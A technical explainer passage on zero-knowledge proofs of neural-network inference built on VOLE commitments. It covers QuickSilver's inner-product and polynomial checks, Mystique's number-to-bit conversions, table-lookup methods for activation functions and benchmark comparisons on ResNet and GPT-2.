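The same algebra works on a whole sum at once. Suppose the prover has committed to two vectors and wants to show that their inner product, the sum of x_i·y_i, equals a public number c. The verifier multiplies the two keys in each position, adds up the results and subtracts c·Δ². Expanding the keys as before, the Δ² terms add up to the inner product minus c, which is zero if the claim is true. What remains is once more a line, with

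A0 = sum of m_xi·m_yi

A1 = sum of (x_i·m_yi + y_i·m_xi)

For example, the vectors (3, 2) and (5, 4) have inner product 15 + 8 = 23. The m values of 3 and 5 are still 10 and 20. The value 2 has m = 6 and key 20, and 4 has m = 9 and key 37. The verifier computes 31·55 + 20·37 − 23·49 = 1,318, which is 5 modulo 101. The prover's A0 is 200 + 54 = 254, or 52, and its A1 is 110 + 42 = 152, or 51. Then 52 + 51·7 = 409, which is also 5.

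The prover never commits to 15 or 8. Besides the commitments to the two vectors, it sends two elements, regardless of the vectors' length. Many inner products can share those two elements, because the parties combine the inner products with the same random multipliers they use for gates.

In Yang and colleagues' tests with vectors of 100 million numbers in the 61-bit field, committing to the vectors took 39.2 seconds and proving the inner product took another 0.7 seconds. In a larger proof, the vectors are often outputs of an earlier step and already committed, so the inner product would add only the 0.7 seconds.

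### Matrix products

A product of two n × n matrices consists of n² inner products of length n. If the result is public, the prover commits to the two input matrices, which takes 2n² field elements, and sends two more for the check. Checking each multiplication gate separately would take another n³ elements, one per multiplication.

Yang and colleagues timed both methods on two secret 1,024 × 1,024 matrices whose product is public, using one thread and a 500 Mbit/s network.

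| Method | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wolverine, gate by gate (no network limit) | 1,627 s | 34 GB |
| QuickSilver, gate by gate | 316 s | 8.6 GB |
| QuickSilver, inner products | 10 s | 25.2 MB |

The gate-by-gate time matches the measured rate of 3.4 million multiplications per second at that network speed. The inner-product method is about 31 times as fast and sends about 1/340 as much data. Both QuickSilver runs used 1 GB of memory. Virgo, a succinct argument, used 148 GB and took 357 seconds on the same problem.

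The formula gives about 16 MB for two matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 entries at 61 bits each, but the measured total was 25.2 MB. The paper does not break down this total, but it would be 3 × 1,024² × 8 bytes, or 25.2 MB, if the software sent each 61-bit number as a 64-bit word and committed to the result as a third matrix. The gate-by-gate figure supports the use of 64-bit words, since 1,024³ numbers take 8.6 GB at 64 bits and only 8.2 GB at 61. The third matrix is less certain. The formula also leaves out the messages for making the correlations, which could account for part of the difference.

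Inside a neural network, the prover has to commit to the result anyway, because the output of one layer is the secret input of the next. In the check, the verifier then subtracts k_c·Δ instead of c·Δ², and the prover subtracts m_c from A1.

A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Committing to the weights takes about 128 MB, once. After that, each new input vector requires commitments to 4,096 outputs, or about 31 KB, plus the communication needed to truncate them. Proving the multiplications gate by gate would send another 128 MB for every input. If the customer supplied the input, the first layer only multiplies committed weights by public numbers, which needs no messages.

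Computation does not fall in the same way. Both parties still have to go through every pair of entries, so the work for a matrix product grows with n³ while the messages grow with n². In the 10-second run, sending 25.2 MB at 500 Mbit/s takes only about 0.4 seconds, and nearly all of the rest is arithmetic. The verifier does part of this arithmetic. For the layer above, it multiplies 16.8 million keys for every input vector it checks.

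### Polynomials of higher degree

Multiplications and inner products are both polynomials of degree 2. QuickSilver extends the method to any polynomial of low degree, so the prover can show that such a polynomial in the committed values equals zero without committing to the intermediate results.

Terms of different degrees produce different powers of Δ, which the verifier must correct for. Suppose the prover wants to show that a committed value s is a bit, meaning that s² − s = 0. Squaring the verifier's key k gives a Δ² term with coefficient s², but in k itself, s is the coefficient of Δ. The verifier therefore multiplies k by Δ and computes k² − k·Δ, in which the coefficient of Δ² is s² − s.

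For s = 1 with m = 12, the key is 19, and the verifier gets 361 − 133 = 228, which is 26. The prover, working with the remaining terms, gets m² + (2s − 1)·m·Δ = 144 + 12·7 = 228 as well. (The prover sends the coefficients 144 and 12, after masking, since it does not know Δ.)

For a polynomial of degree d, the verifier multiplies each part of degree h by Δ^(d − h), so that the values of all the parts are added together in the coefficient of Δ^d. The prover sends d masked coefficients instead of two, but only once for a whole set of t polynomials. The soundness error is at most (d + t)/p^r.

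The mask must also be a polynomial, with d random coefficients. The parties build it by multiplying several correlations together, adding a fresh correlation after each multiplication to fill in the lower coefficients. Without these additions, a dishonest verifier could choose Δ = 0 and set all its keys to 0, which forces every m to be 0. The product would then have only its highest coefficient, and the mask would not hide the lower coefficients of the polynomial it is added to.

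Yang and colleagues tested the method on a problem from lattice cryptography, where the prover shows that 1,024 secret numbers are each −1, 0 or 1 and satisfy a public set of linear equations. Each number x must satisfy (x + 1)·x·(x − 1) = 0, which has degree 3. The proof took 2 milliseconds and 4.1 KB, compared with 220 milliseconds and 32.8 KB for Wolverine. Almost all of the 4.1 KB comes from committing to the 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each. A prover could use the same equation to show that every weight in a network with three-valued weights is one of the allowed values.

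Higher degrees also let the prover skip intermediate commitments. To prove that w is the product of four committed values, the prover commits to three products in the circuit method. With degree 4, the verifier multiplies the four keys and subtracts k_w·Δ³, and the prover commits only to w. For a million such products, the prover sends one million correction values plus two extra masked coefficients, instead of three million correction values. In Baum and Scholl's general version, the parties let the degree grow through several layers of multiplications and commit to a fresh value only when the degree reaches a limit d. They estimate that a circuit with m multiplications then needs at most about m/log d + d elements.

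Integer arithmetic is another possible use. Production systems often compute in 32-bit integers that wrap around at 2^32, which a proof in a prime field does not reproduce directly. Each output bit of a 32-bit multiplication is a polynomial of degree at most 8,192 in the 64 input bits. Yang and colleagues calculate that a batch of about 33,000 multiplications would require about 128 bits of communication per multiplication, of which 96 commit to the inputs and the output. They give no timing, and the proof may be slow because the prover's work in their general method grows with the square of the degree.

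The degree also limits how useful polynomials are for activation functions. Showing that a number lies in a range takes one factor for each value in the range, so an 8-bit range needs degree 256. A fixed-point activation with 12 fractional bits takes 4,096 values between 0 and 1 alone. The prover can split such a number into bits and check each one with s² − s = 0, but committing to each bit in the 61-bit field requires a 61-bit correction value, compared with one bit of traffic in a Boolean circuit. Matrix products are most efficient in the large field, so a prover needs a way to convert committed numbers between the two fields to get both savings.

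## Mystique: proving a deep image classifier by switching between numbers and bits

Mystique, which Weng and colleagues published in 2021, proves the linear layers of a neural network in a large prime field and the non-linear layers in Boolean circuits. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, describe it as QuickSilver with a more efficient proof for matrix products and three kinds of conversion, including those between numbers and bits and between fixed-point and floating-point numbers.

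The third conversion links data that the prover has committed to publicly with values committed through VOLE correlations. A VOLE commitment exists only between one prover and one verifier, so a provider could commit to different weights with each customer. This conversion lets the provider publish a single commitment to its weights and prove to each customer that the inference used those weights.

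A convolution followed by ReLU takes four steps:

1. The parties prove the convolution in the 61-bit field.
2. They convert each output into 61 committed bits.
3. A Boolean circuit drops the extra fractional bits and applies ReLU.
4. They convert the result back into a field element for the next layer.

The second and fourth steps are difficult because the two kinds of commitment use unrelated keys. The verifier holds one global key for the 61-bit field and another, from a field of 2^128 elements, for bits. The prover can commit to 61 bits and claim that they are the binary form of a committed number, but must also prove this to the verifier.

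### Converting a number with a random mask

Both directions use an edaBit (extended doubly authenticated bits), a random number r that the prover has committed to twice, once as a field element and once as a string of bits. Escudero and colleagues introduced edaBits in 2020 for multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them sees in full. Those parties have to build r from private pieces so that none of them learns it, but a zero-knowledge proof can skip this step because the prover may know r. *Appenzeller to Brie* (Baum, Braun and colleagues, 2021) adapted edaBits to zero-knowledge proofs at the same time as Mystique.

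Suppose the field's modulus is the 5-bit prime 31 and the prover has committed to x = 19. The parties also have an edaBit for r = 22, whose bits are 10110.

1. Both parties subtract the commitment to r from the commitment to x, which needs no communication. The prover opens the result, 19 − 22 = −3, which is 28 modulo 31.
2. Both parties write 28 in binary as 11100. A Boolean circuit adds this public number to the committed bits of r and gets 110010, which is 50.
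3. The circuit subtracts 31, because the sum is at least 31, and outputs 10011. These five committed bits are the binary form of 19.

The verifier sees only 28. Since r was random, all 31 possible values of x are still equally likely. Each edaBit, like each correlation, can hide only one number. The circuit also has to subtract 31 when the sum is exactly 31, otherwise zero could be represented as either 11111 or 00000.

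Once the bits are available, ReLU is easy to compute. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of this field, from 16 to 30, so 19 stands for −12. These are exactly the numbers whose top bit is 1, so the circuit ANDs each of the other four bits with the opposite of the top bit. For 19, this gives 00000. The same method works for the prime 2^61 − 1, where ReLU takes 60 AND gates after the conversion to bits.

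To convert back to the field in Baum and colleagues' version, the prover commits to the result as a field element and adds a fresh mask. If the mask is 13, the prover opens 0 + 13 = 13. A Boolean circuit then adds the committed bits 00000 and 01101 and checks that the sum is 13. The verifier does not learn that this neuron's output was zero.

### Testing that the two commitments agree

The conversion relies on the mask being the same number in both forms. Suppose the prover commits to 22 in the field but to the bits of 8. The opened value is still 28, but the circuit computes 28 + 8 = 36 and outputs 5. The prover has turned −12 into 5, so ReLU outputs 5 when it should output 0.

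To catch this, the parties add a second edaBit to the first, summing the field elements in the field and the bit strings in a Boolean circuit, then open both sums and check that they match. If the second edaBit is for the number 5, an honest first edaBit gives 22 + 5 = 27 both ways. The false one gives 27 in the field and 8 + 5 = 13 in bits, so the verifier rejects it. The prover can avoid detection only if the second edaBit is wrong by the opposite amount. For instance, if it has 5 in the field and the bits of 19, both sums are 27.

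The remaining defence is Wolverine's cut-and-choose method, with each bucket holding B masks instead of helper triples. The parties compare each number with every mask in its bucket, so a false number passes only if all B masks have matching errors.

Baum and colleagues found that the parties can skip the random edaBits as a separate stage. Since the prover knows x, it can commit to the bits of x directly, and the parties can test x and its bits as though they were an edaBit. This avoids the modular addition circuit for each conversion. But the original test shuffles all the pairs together and opens some of them, which would reveal real activations. Their version keeps one real pair in each bucket and shuffles and opens only the masks. This more restricted shuffle needed a new soundness proof.

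The proof covers buckets of three, four or five masks, and smaller buckets need bigger batches. For a soundness error of 2^−40, a batch must hold about a million conversions with three masks each, about 10,300 with four, or 1,024 with five. Neural networks easily have enough conversions to fill such batches. Hao and colleagues mention a layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 800,000 ReLUs.

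The test also tolerates some cheating in the random multiplications that the addition circuits use. The prover supplies these, and the parties check only a small sample of them. By falsifying the others, a prover can flip the output of chosen AND gates. In a ripple-carry adder, which adds bit by bit from the right, any fixed set of flips either leaves the sum correct for every input or makes it wrong for every input. The prover has to choose the flips before the shuffle, so an adder altered to let a false pair pass will make an honest pair fail if the shuffle puts one there instead.

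The sum of two numbers can also be one bit longer than either, and the parties need that carry bit as a field element. They convert it with a one-bit edaBit, called a daBit. Checking that a daBit's field element is really 0 or 1 takes a multiplication, but Baum and colleagues show that it is enough to check that the bit and the field element are both odd or both even. Any other error gets multiplied by a large power of two, and no other falsified value can cancel it.

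Together these changes reduce the traffic for a 32-bit conversion from 1,442 bits to 579, in a batch of about a million with a 2^−40 error. The formula gives about 1,100 bits for a 61-bit number, as much as committing to 18 products in the 61-bit field. For integers modulo 2^32, where the parties can ignore the carry, it gives 480 bits. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 1,442-bit baseline uses Wolverine's check, which sends seven bits for each AND gate. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that QuickSilver's check, which Mystique already uses, would narrow the gap.

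### Truncation and comparison

The same test can replace a Boolean circuit for truncation, an operation almost every linear layer needs. To drop the two lowest bits of 13, the prover commits to the upper part, 3, and the lower part, 1. The parties check in the field that 13 = 4·3 + 1, which needs no multiplication of secrets. They then use the conversion test to check that each part fits in its allotted bits. Without this second check, the prover could claim an upper part of 2 and a lower part of 5.

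The prover can also use truncation to check whether a is less than b, by truncating a − b until only its sign bit is left. This works only if the inputs leave a spare bit, so that the difference cannot overflow. Hao and colleagues consider such assumptions about input size a weakness of these protocols. Mystique instead does truncation and comparison in Boolean circuits, which use more gates but accept any number in the field.

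### Floating-point accuracy

Mystique's other conversion is between fixed-point numbers and IEEE-754 single precision, the standard 32-bit floating-point format. This format represents a number with a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits, so tiny and huge numbers have about the same relative accuracy.

Floating point helps most in functions whose intermediate results vary widely in size. For example, a normalization layer might divide a deviation of 1,000 by the square root of a variance of 1,000,000, which should give 1. In fixed point with 12 fractional bits, the inverse square root, 0.001, rounds to 4/4096, so the result is about 0.977. In floating point, the error is less than one part in a million. The result must still be converted back to fixed point before the next linear layer, so floating point improves accuracy only within each function.

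How much a network benefits is less clear. Xing and colleagues warn that simply scaling and truncating numbers can reduce accuracy significantly, but for image classifiers the loss seems small. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) measured 76.0% accuracy for ResNet-50 with only 10 fractional bits, against 76.5% for the standard version. Their system looks up non-linear functions in tables instead of computing them in steps, which avoids some of the accumulated rounding.

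Mystique also integrates its conversions and proofs into Rosetta, a privacy framework based on the machine learning library TensorFlow. According to Xing and colleagues, developers can call them from Rosetta without dealing with the cryptography.

### Where the time goes

Converting a number to bits and back takes roughly 240 AND gates, even before the parties test the masks, while the ReLU in between takes 60. In each direction, adding the mask to a 61-bit number takes 61 AND gates, because a ripple-carry adder uses one per bit, and the correction modulo p takes about as many again. Hao and colleagues state that, in general, each conversion takes at least on the order of log p multiplications, where log p is the bit length of the field's prime.

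Harder functions take far more gates to compute than the 240 needed to convert the number. Hao and colleagues give 3,000 to 11,000 for an exponential, division or inverse square root. A more efficient conversion like that of Baum and colleagues would therefore speed up ReLU far more than softmax or normalization. Floating point partly explains the high counts. Multiplying the significant digits of two single-precision numbers by the schoolbook method takes 24 × 24 = 576 AND gates just to form the partial products, which the circuit must then add up.

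Hao and colleagues report that non-linear functions took eight minutes in Mystique's ResNet-101 proof. This was more than 80% of the total, so the whole proof took less than ten minutes, and the rest, including all the convolutions, took less than two. Weng, Mystique's first author, is also an author of that paper, so the figure does not come only from competitors.

This reverses the proportions of ordinary inference, where convolutions account for nearly all the arithmetic and a ReLU is a single comparison. In the proof, QuickSilver's inner-product check covers a whole sum of products with a single commitment to the result, while each activation needs hundreds or thousands of separately checked gates. Non-linear functions therefore took at least four-fifths of Mystique's proving time, and convolutions took less than a fifth.

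Mystique also requires a lot of communication. Chen and colleagues list its proof for ResNet-50 at 1.27 GB. Their own succinct argument is only 85 KB, but it took about an hour and three-quarters to produce on a server with 64 threads. Committing to ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights at 64 bits each takes about 205 MB, so even if the 1.27 GB includes this, more than 80% of the traffic comes from the rest of the proof.

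Later VOLE-based systems kept the linear layers in the prime field but stopped converting to bits. Hao and colleagues used table lookups to prove the non-linear functions 50 to 179 times as fast as Mystique. *An Efficient and Extensible Zero-knowledge Proof Framework for Neural Networks* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 41-fold speedup for all of ResNet-101.

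## Table lookups for activation functions: two systems of 2024

Hao and colleagues avoid Mystique's conversions to bits by keeping activations in the 61-bit field. Both parties hold a public table that lists each input of a function beside its output. The prover shows that a committed input and a committed output come from the same row, without revealing which row.

A single table covering the whole field would be too large to use. With p = 2^61 − 1, it would have about 2.3 × 10^18 rows and take up 37 exabytes at 16 bytes per row. The prover instead splits each number into short digits, looks up each digit in a small table, and combines the results. Most of the design is meant to keep these steps from giving the prover new ways to cheat.

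### Proving a lookup

Hao and colleagues adapt Yibin Yang and David Heath's method for proving reads from memory. The parties keep a list of reads and a list of writes. Each entry has an input, its output and a version number that counts how often the prover has read that row. For example, if a table maps 1 to 8 and the prover looks up 1 twice, that row's version number rises from 0 to 2.

1. The write list starts with every row at version 0: (0, 5, 0), (1, 8, 0) and (2, 9, 0).
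2. For each lookup, the parties add the row at its current version to the read list and the same row at the next version to the write list. The two lookups add (1, 8, 0) and (1, 8, 1) to the reads, and (1, 8, 1) and (1, 8, 2) to the writes.
3. At the end, the parties add every row at its final version to the read list: (0, 5, 0), (1, 8, 2) and (2, 9, 0).

Both lists now hold the same five entries in a different order. If the prover claims that 1 maps to 7, the lookup adds (1, 7, 0) to the reads and (1, 7, 1) to the writes, and nothing in the write list matches (1, 7, 0). Further false lookups don't help, because each one writes a version one higher than it reads, so the read with the lowest version never has a matching write. The lists could match only if the version numbers wrapped around the field, which would take 2^61 − 1 lookups. Without version numbers, the prover could cheat, because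 the false pair (1, 7) would be added to both lists and cancel out.

The verifier doesn't know which row the prover reads, so the prover commits to the version numbers as well as the outputs. The parties then have to check that two lists of mostly hidden entries match. In the standard method, the verifier sends random numbers once the lists are complete. Both parties use one of them to combine the three parts of each entry into a single number, which needs no messages, and subtract that number from another of them. They multiply the results for the reads together, do the same for the writes, and check that the two products are equal. Lists with the same entries always give equal products. The probability that different lists do so is about the length of the list divided by p. For half a million entries that is about 2^−42, so a very large layer needs more than one batch to stay below 2^−40.

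For a table of T rows and N lookups, each list has T + N entries, and the two products take about 2(T + N) multiplications. The first T entries of the write list are public, so the parties can multiply those without a proof, which leaves T + 2N multiplications to prove. With 4,096 rows, that is 2.004 multiplications per lookup for a million lookups and about six for a thousand.

Neural networks suit this method because each layer applies the same function many thousands of times. Hao and colleagues also ran Caulk, a succinct lookup argument, on a table of 4,096 rows. Caulk took 177 milliseconds per lookup, compared with 0.069 milliseconds for their own method.

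### Splitting a number into digits

In their tests, Hao and colleagues use 12-bit digits, except for the top digit, so most tables have 4,096 rows. The prover commits to the digits of a number. Both parties multiply each digit by its place value, add the results and check that the sum equals the original number. This check requires no multiplication of secrets. The prover also shows that each digit is in range, using a lookup with no output.

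For each positive number, which has 60 bits and so five digits, the prover sends the five digits, five version numbers and ten products, or 160 bytes if each value takes 8. At the end, the prover sends another 16 bytes for each row of the table, for its final version number and one more product. A thousand numbers would then need 160,000 bytes plus 65,536 for the table, a total of 0.215 MB (counting 2^20 bytes to the megabyte), which matches what Hao and colleagues measured. At 100,000 numbers the table adds little, and the traffic is about 163 bytes per number.

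The two checks are not enough for numbers that may be negative. In the field modulo 101 used in earlier examples, every number fits in seven bits, which the prover can split into a top digit of three bits and a low digit of four. The digits of 20 are 1 and 4, because 16·1 + 4 = 20. But the prover could also use the digits 7 and 9, which pass both checks because they are in range and 16·7 + 9 = 121, which equals 20 modulo 101. Numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negative numbers, so a ReLU that relied on the digits 7 and 9 would treat the input as negative, because 121 is above 50, and return 0 instead of 20.

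To prevent this, the prover must also show that the digits represent a number less than p. The parties can skip this step if they both know that the number is positive, because the digits then have one fewer bit, which is too few to represent x + p. For the prime 2^61 − 1, only zero has a second set of digits, since 61 bits can represent p but nothing larger. More numbers have a second set when the prime is further below a power of two.

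### Comparing digit by digit

A two-digit number is smaller than another if its top digit is smaller, or if the top digits are equal and its low digit is smaller. A direct proof of this would look up whether each pair of corresponding digits is "smaller" and whether it is "equal", then combine the results by multiplication. For k digits, this takes 2k lookups and k multiplications.

Hao and colleagues reduce this to k + 1 lookups by packing both facts into one code. Suppose the test is whether a number is below 101, whose base-16 digits are 6 and 5. The top digit's table returns 8 if the digit is smaller than 6, 2 if it equals 6, and 0 if it is larger. The low digit's table compares its digit with 5 and returns 4, 1 or 0 in the same way. The parties add the two codes, and each sum identifies one combination because the nonzero codes are different powers of two. A last table maps 6, 8, 9 and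 12 to yes and the other sums to no.

The correct digits of 20 are 1 and 4. Both are smaller than the digits of 101, so the sum is 8 + 4 = 12 and the answer is yes. The incorrect digits 7 and 9 are both larger, so the sum is 0, the answer is no, and the verifier rejects the proof.

With five digits, the last table has 3^5 = 243 rows rather than 2^10 = 1,024, because a digit can't be both smaller than another and equal to it. Hao and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover might be able to exploit the impossible combinations if the table included them. The digit tables also replace the separate range checks, since these tables contain only valid digits.

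### Truncating negative numbers

To truncate a positive number, the prover splits it at the right place and keeps the upper part. For a negative number, this gives the wrong result. In the field modulo 101, −21 is 80. Dropping the two lowest bits of 80 leaves 20, but −21 divided by 4 and rounded down is −6.

The solution is to flip the number's bits, truncate, and flip them back. Flipping every bit of a signed integer x gives −x − 1, so −21 becomes 20. Truncating 20 by two bits gives 5, and flipping again gives −5 − 1 = −6. To do this without revealing the sign, the parties use a committed bit b, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and compute

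x̄ = (2b − 1)·x − (1 − b)

This leaves a positive number unchanged and flips a negative one. The prover truncates x̄ as a positive number, and the parties apply the same formula to the result.

In Hao and colleagues' tests, truncating a number of unknown sign took 28.9 microseconds, compared with 9.0 for a number known to be positive. Most of the difference comes from finding the sign.

### One ReLU from input to output

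ReLU needs the same sign bit. The result of the test "is x below (p + 1)/2?" has to stay secret because it would reveal to the verifier which neurons are active. The steps below follow one ReLU in the field modulo 101, where 51, with digits 3 and 3, is the first value that represents a negative number. The input is −20, stored as 81.

1. The prover commits to the digits 5 and 1, and the parties check that 16·5 + 1 − 81 = 0.
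2. The prover looks up each digit once and gets two codes, one for the comparison with 101 and one for the comparison with 51. The digit 5 is smaller than 6 but larger than 3, so its codes are 8 and 0. The digit 1 is smaller than both 5 and 3, so its codes are 4 and 4.
3. The parties add the codes for each comparison and get 12 and 4.
4. The prover looks up both sums in the last table. For 12 the answer is yes, and the prover opens it to show that the digits are genuine. For 4 the answer is no, which stays committed as the bit 0.
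5. The prover multiplies 81 by that bit, commits to the result, 0, and proves the product with QuickSilver's check.

For an input of 20, the comparison with 51 gives codes of 8 and 0, the answer is yes, and the output is 20·1 = 20.

In the actual field, a value has four 12-bit digits and a 13-bit top digit, so a ReLU takes seven lookups and 15 multiplications. For each ReLU, the prover sends 24 committed values and 15 products, or 312 bytes. The tables have about 25,000 rows in total, at 16 bytes each. With the tables included, 100,000 ReLUs take 30.14 MB, which matches the measured traffic. Mystique's method needs roughly 300 AND gates for the same function, not counting its tests of the masks.

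Truncating a ReLU's input takes longer than the ReLU itself, which takes 19 microseconds. A prover can avoid most of this time by applying ReLU before truncation. The result is the same, and because a ReLU output is never negative, the prover can use the faster truncation. The two steps then take about 28 microseconds instead of 48.

### Exponentials and division

To compute an exponential, the prover uses the rule e^−(a+b) = e^−a · e^−b. It splits the input into digits, looks up the exponential of each digit's contribution and multiplies the results. For e^−2.5 with 12 fractional bits, the input is 10,240, which splits into the digits 2, representing 2, and 2,048, representing 0.5. The tables return 554 for e^−2 and 2,484 for e^−0.5, both in units of 1/4096. Their product, truncated by 12 bits, is 335, while the true answer rounds to 336. Every table output is at most 4,096, so the prover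 can multiply several of them before it has to truncate.

Division uses an iterative method that Robert Goldschmidt described in 1964. To compute 1/5, the prover finds the largest power of two not above 5, which is 4. It proves this by committing to 4 and 7, looking up the pair in a table of ranges, and showing that 5 lies between them. Dividing 5 by 4 gives 1.25. The leading bits of 1.25 select one of 64 rows in a second table, and that row holds the two coefficients of a line that approximates 1/z for z near 1.25. The line gives roughly 0.8, and dividing by 4 again gives roughly 0.2. Extra rounds of multiplication make the result more accurate. Hao and colleagues use no extra rounds for division and one for the reciprocal square root.

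The other functions combine these parts. Sigmoid is an exponential and a division, and GELU uses a known approximation based on sigmoid. For softmax, the prover subtracts the largest input from every input, takes exponentials and divides each by their sum. A softmax over 256 numbers divides by a sum of at most 256, so with 12 fractional bits the division only has to handle 20-bit numbers.

To prove which input is largest, the prover supplies a value y and shows that y − x is nonnegative for every input x and that the product of these differences is zero. The zero product ensures that y is one of the inputs.

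### Timings against Mystique

Hao and colleagues built their system on the same emp-toolkit library as Mystique, and ran it and Mystique's code on one thread of the same Amazon server with a simulated 500 Mbit/s network. Each test proved 100,000 evaluations.

| Function | Lookups | Mystique | Speedup | Traffic, lookups | Traffic, Mystique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.9 s | 193.8 s | 102× | 30 MB | 58 MB |
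| Exponential | 8.7 s | 1,130.0 s | 130× | 99 MB | 291 MB |
| GELU | 32.7 s | 2,711.7 s | 83× | 338 MB | 655 MB |
| Softmax of 10 numbers | 78.3 s | 14,049.6 s | 179× | 816 MB | 3,972 MB |
| Normalization of 16 numbers | 176.1 s | 9,642.6 s | 55× | 1,787 MB | 2,220 MB |

Communication fell by a factor of 1.2 to 4.9 across all the machine learning functions tested. Network speed made little difference to the times. The ReLU test took 2.1 seconds at 200 Mbit/s and 1.9 seconds at 1 Gbit/s.

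Based on the gate counts, the gain should be smaller than this. QuickSilver can prove 300 AND gates in about 40 microseconds on one thread, but the re-run of Mystique took 1,938 microseconds per ReLU. The mask tests explain only part of the gap. Mystique's prover and verifier exchanged about 600 bytes per ReLU, and every AND gate takes at least one bit, so there were fewer than 5,000 gates, which QuickSilver could prove in about 650 microseconds. At least two-thirds of the time probably went to something other than proving gates, and faster code might have reduced it. The lookup system also took longer than its operations should. Its 15 multiplications should take about 3 microseconds and sending the data another 5, but a ReLU took 19.

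The re-run times also can't simply be multiplied to estimate the time for a full network. At 1,938 microseconds each, the 800,000 ReLUs in one layer of ResNet-50 would take 26 minutes, yet Mystique took about eight minutes for all the non-linear functions in ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design. That proof must have used smaller images, more threads or both.

Hao and colleagues timed each function separately and did not prove a complete network. If non-linear functions take 80% of a proof and become 100 times as fast, the whole proof becomes only about five times as fast, and the linear layers then take nearly all of the time. The comparison with Mystique also slightly favours lookups, because Mystique computes these functions in floating point and the lookup system uses fixed point.

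### Checking an answer instead of computing it

Lu and colleagues did prove inference for complete networks. Their system is also based on VOLE, according to Peng and colleagues and to *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with three of the same authors. The system expresses every non-linear function through range relations and exponent relations. A range relation holds when a committed number lies between two bounds. An exponent relation holds when one committed number is the exponential of another, which the prover can show with a table lookup.

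The saving comes from letting the prover supply the answer. Hao and colleagues use this idea for the maximum, but their division retraces a calculation. Qu and colleagues, whose own rules for non-linear layers resemble those of Lu and colleagues, write out how a single range relation can confirm a division. If z is x/y rounded to the nearest whole number, then

y·(2z − 1) ≤ 2x < y·(2z + 1)

For 17 divided by 5, rounded to the nearest integer, the prover commits to 3, and the parties check that 5(2·3 − 1) ≤ 2·17 < 5(2·3 + 1), or 25 ≤ 34 < 35. The answer 4 would fail because its lower bound, 35, is more than 34. Square roots work the same way. If y is the rounded square root of x, the check is (2y − 1)² ≤ 4x < (2y + 1)². The rounded root of 30 is 5, since 81 ≤ 120 < 121.

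The prover can prove each inequality by splitting the difference between its two sides into digits, which shows that the difference is not negative. At the rates of Hao and colleagues, two such checks on 60-bit numbers would require sending about 320 bytes, compared with about 1,160 for their division. The range check also accepts only the correctly rounded answer, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the first approximation.

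Lu and colleagues report that their proofs are between 168.6 and 477.2 times as fast as Mystique's for individual non-linear layers, and 41.4 times as fast for the whole of ResNet-101. If non-linear functions take 80% of Mystique's time, speeding up only that part cannot make the whole proof more than five times as fast. Either the linear layers also became about ten times as fast, or the non-linear functions took about 98% of the time in the run that Lu and colleagues used for comparison.

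Published times for Mystique's ResNet-101 proof also differ. Peng and colleagues report 262 seconds for the proof, while Hao and colleagues report about eight minutes for the non-linear functions alone. With a 41.4-fold speedup, the proof would take about 6 seconds based on the first figure and 12 seconds or more based on the second.

### Proving GPT-2

Lu and colleagues also proved an inference by GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, in 287.1 seconds. They report that this was 35.7 times as fast as ZKML, a succinct argument system. Peng and colleagues report that the run used an eight-core desktop processor with 32 GB of memory, that verification took 63 seconds, and that the proof was 4.5 GB.

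Qu and colleagues ran the same system on a 16-core server with 32 threads and a 500 Mbit/s network. The prover took 112.3 seconds, including data transfer, the verifier took 31.4 seconds, and the proof was 2.24 GB. Sending the proof at this speed takes about 36 seconds, a third of the prover's time. The proof size doesn't depend on the processor, so the two runs must have differed in something else, such as input length or software version. Committing to 117 million weights at 8 bytes each takes about 0.94 GB. If the 2.24 GB includes this, a provider who answers many questions for the same verifier would send less for each answer after the first.

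The same comparison gives 6,096 seconds for the system of Hao and colleagues, but Qu and colleagues estimated this by adding up times from Hao and colleagues' paper, saying that the code was not public. The estimate looks much too high. The GPT-2 test by Qu and colleagues used 32 tokens, which requires about 1.2 million GELUs and normalizing about 600,000 numbers. At the published speeds, the GELUs would take about six and a half minutes on one thread and the normalization a little over one minute. Softmax and truncation might add another two, for a total of about ten minutes rather than 100. Hao and colleagues have released code for their functions, so someone could now measure the difference directly, although the linear layers would need to come from another system.

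Qu and colleagues built a succinct argument with a 101 KB proof rather than a VOLE-based system, partly because a customer can download the proof and anyone can check it. They also argue that VOLE-based systems gain little from extra processor cores, because the network limits how fast the prover can send its corrections. Their statement that VOLE-based systems must stay interactive is too strong, since QuickSilver's online phase can be a single message.

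One technique from Qu and colleagues could still help a VOLE-based prover. Each rounding requires the prover to prove another range relation, so they merge neighbouring steps and round once at the end. In their 32-token test, this halves the number of rounded values in each GELU layer, from 196,608 to 98,304, and roughly halves it for normalization. Merging never increases the rounding error, because the final result is the nearest whole number to the exact value of the combined steps. Over GPT-2's 12 layers, it would remove about 1.2 million range checks from the GELUs alone. If each check takes 160 bytes of communication, as a 60-bit range check does in the system of Hao and colleagues, this would save about 190 MB.

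## LogVOLE and other protocols that send or compute less

Before proving any layer, the prover has to commit to the model's weights by sending one 61-bit correction per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, this comes to 61 GB, which takes about 8 minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s and about 81 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The corrections are almost four times the size of the same weights stored at 16 bits each.

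This traffic is needed once per verifier, because each verifier has its own Δ and keys. Committing the same weights to a hundred verifiers takes 6.1 TB. Each answer then adds traffic for the activations, since the communication of VOLE-based proofs usually grows linearly with the circuit, as Yibin Yang (2025) notes in *Justvengers*.

### Sum-check: proving a layer without committing to all of it

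AntMan, a VOLE-based system from 2022, was the first to send less than one field element per gate for general circuits. *Interactive Line-Point Zero-Knowledge with Sublinear Communication and Linear Computation*, by Lin, Xing and Yao, gives its communication as about |C|^(3/4) field elements for a circuit with |C| gates. For a billion gates, that is roughly 5.6 million elements, ignoring constant factors. AntMan relies on encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the prover's work grows faster than the circuit.

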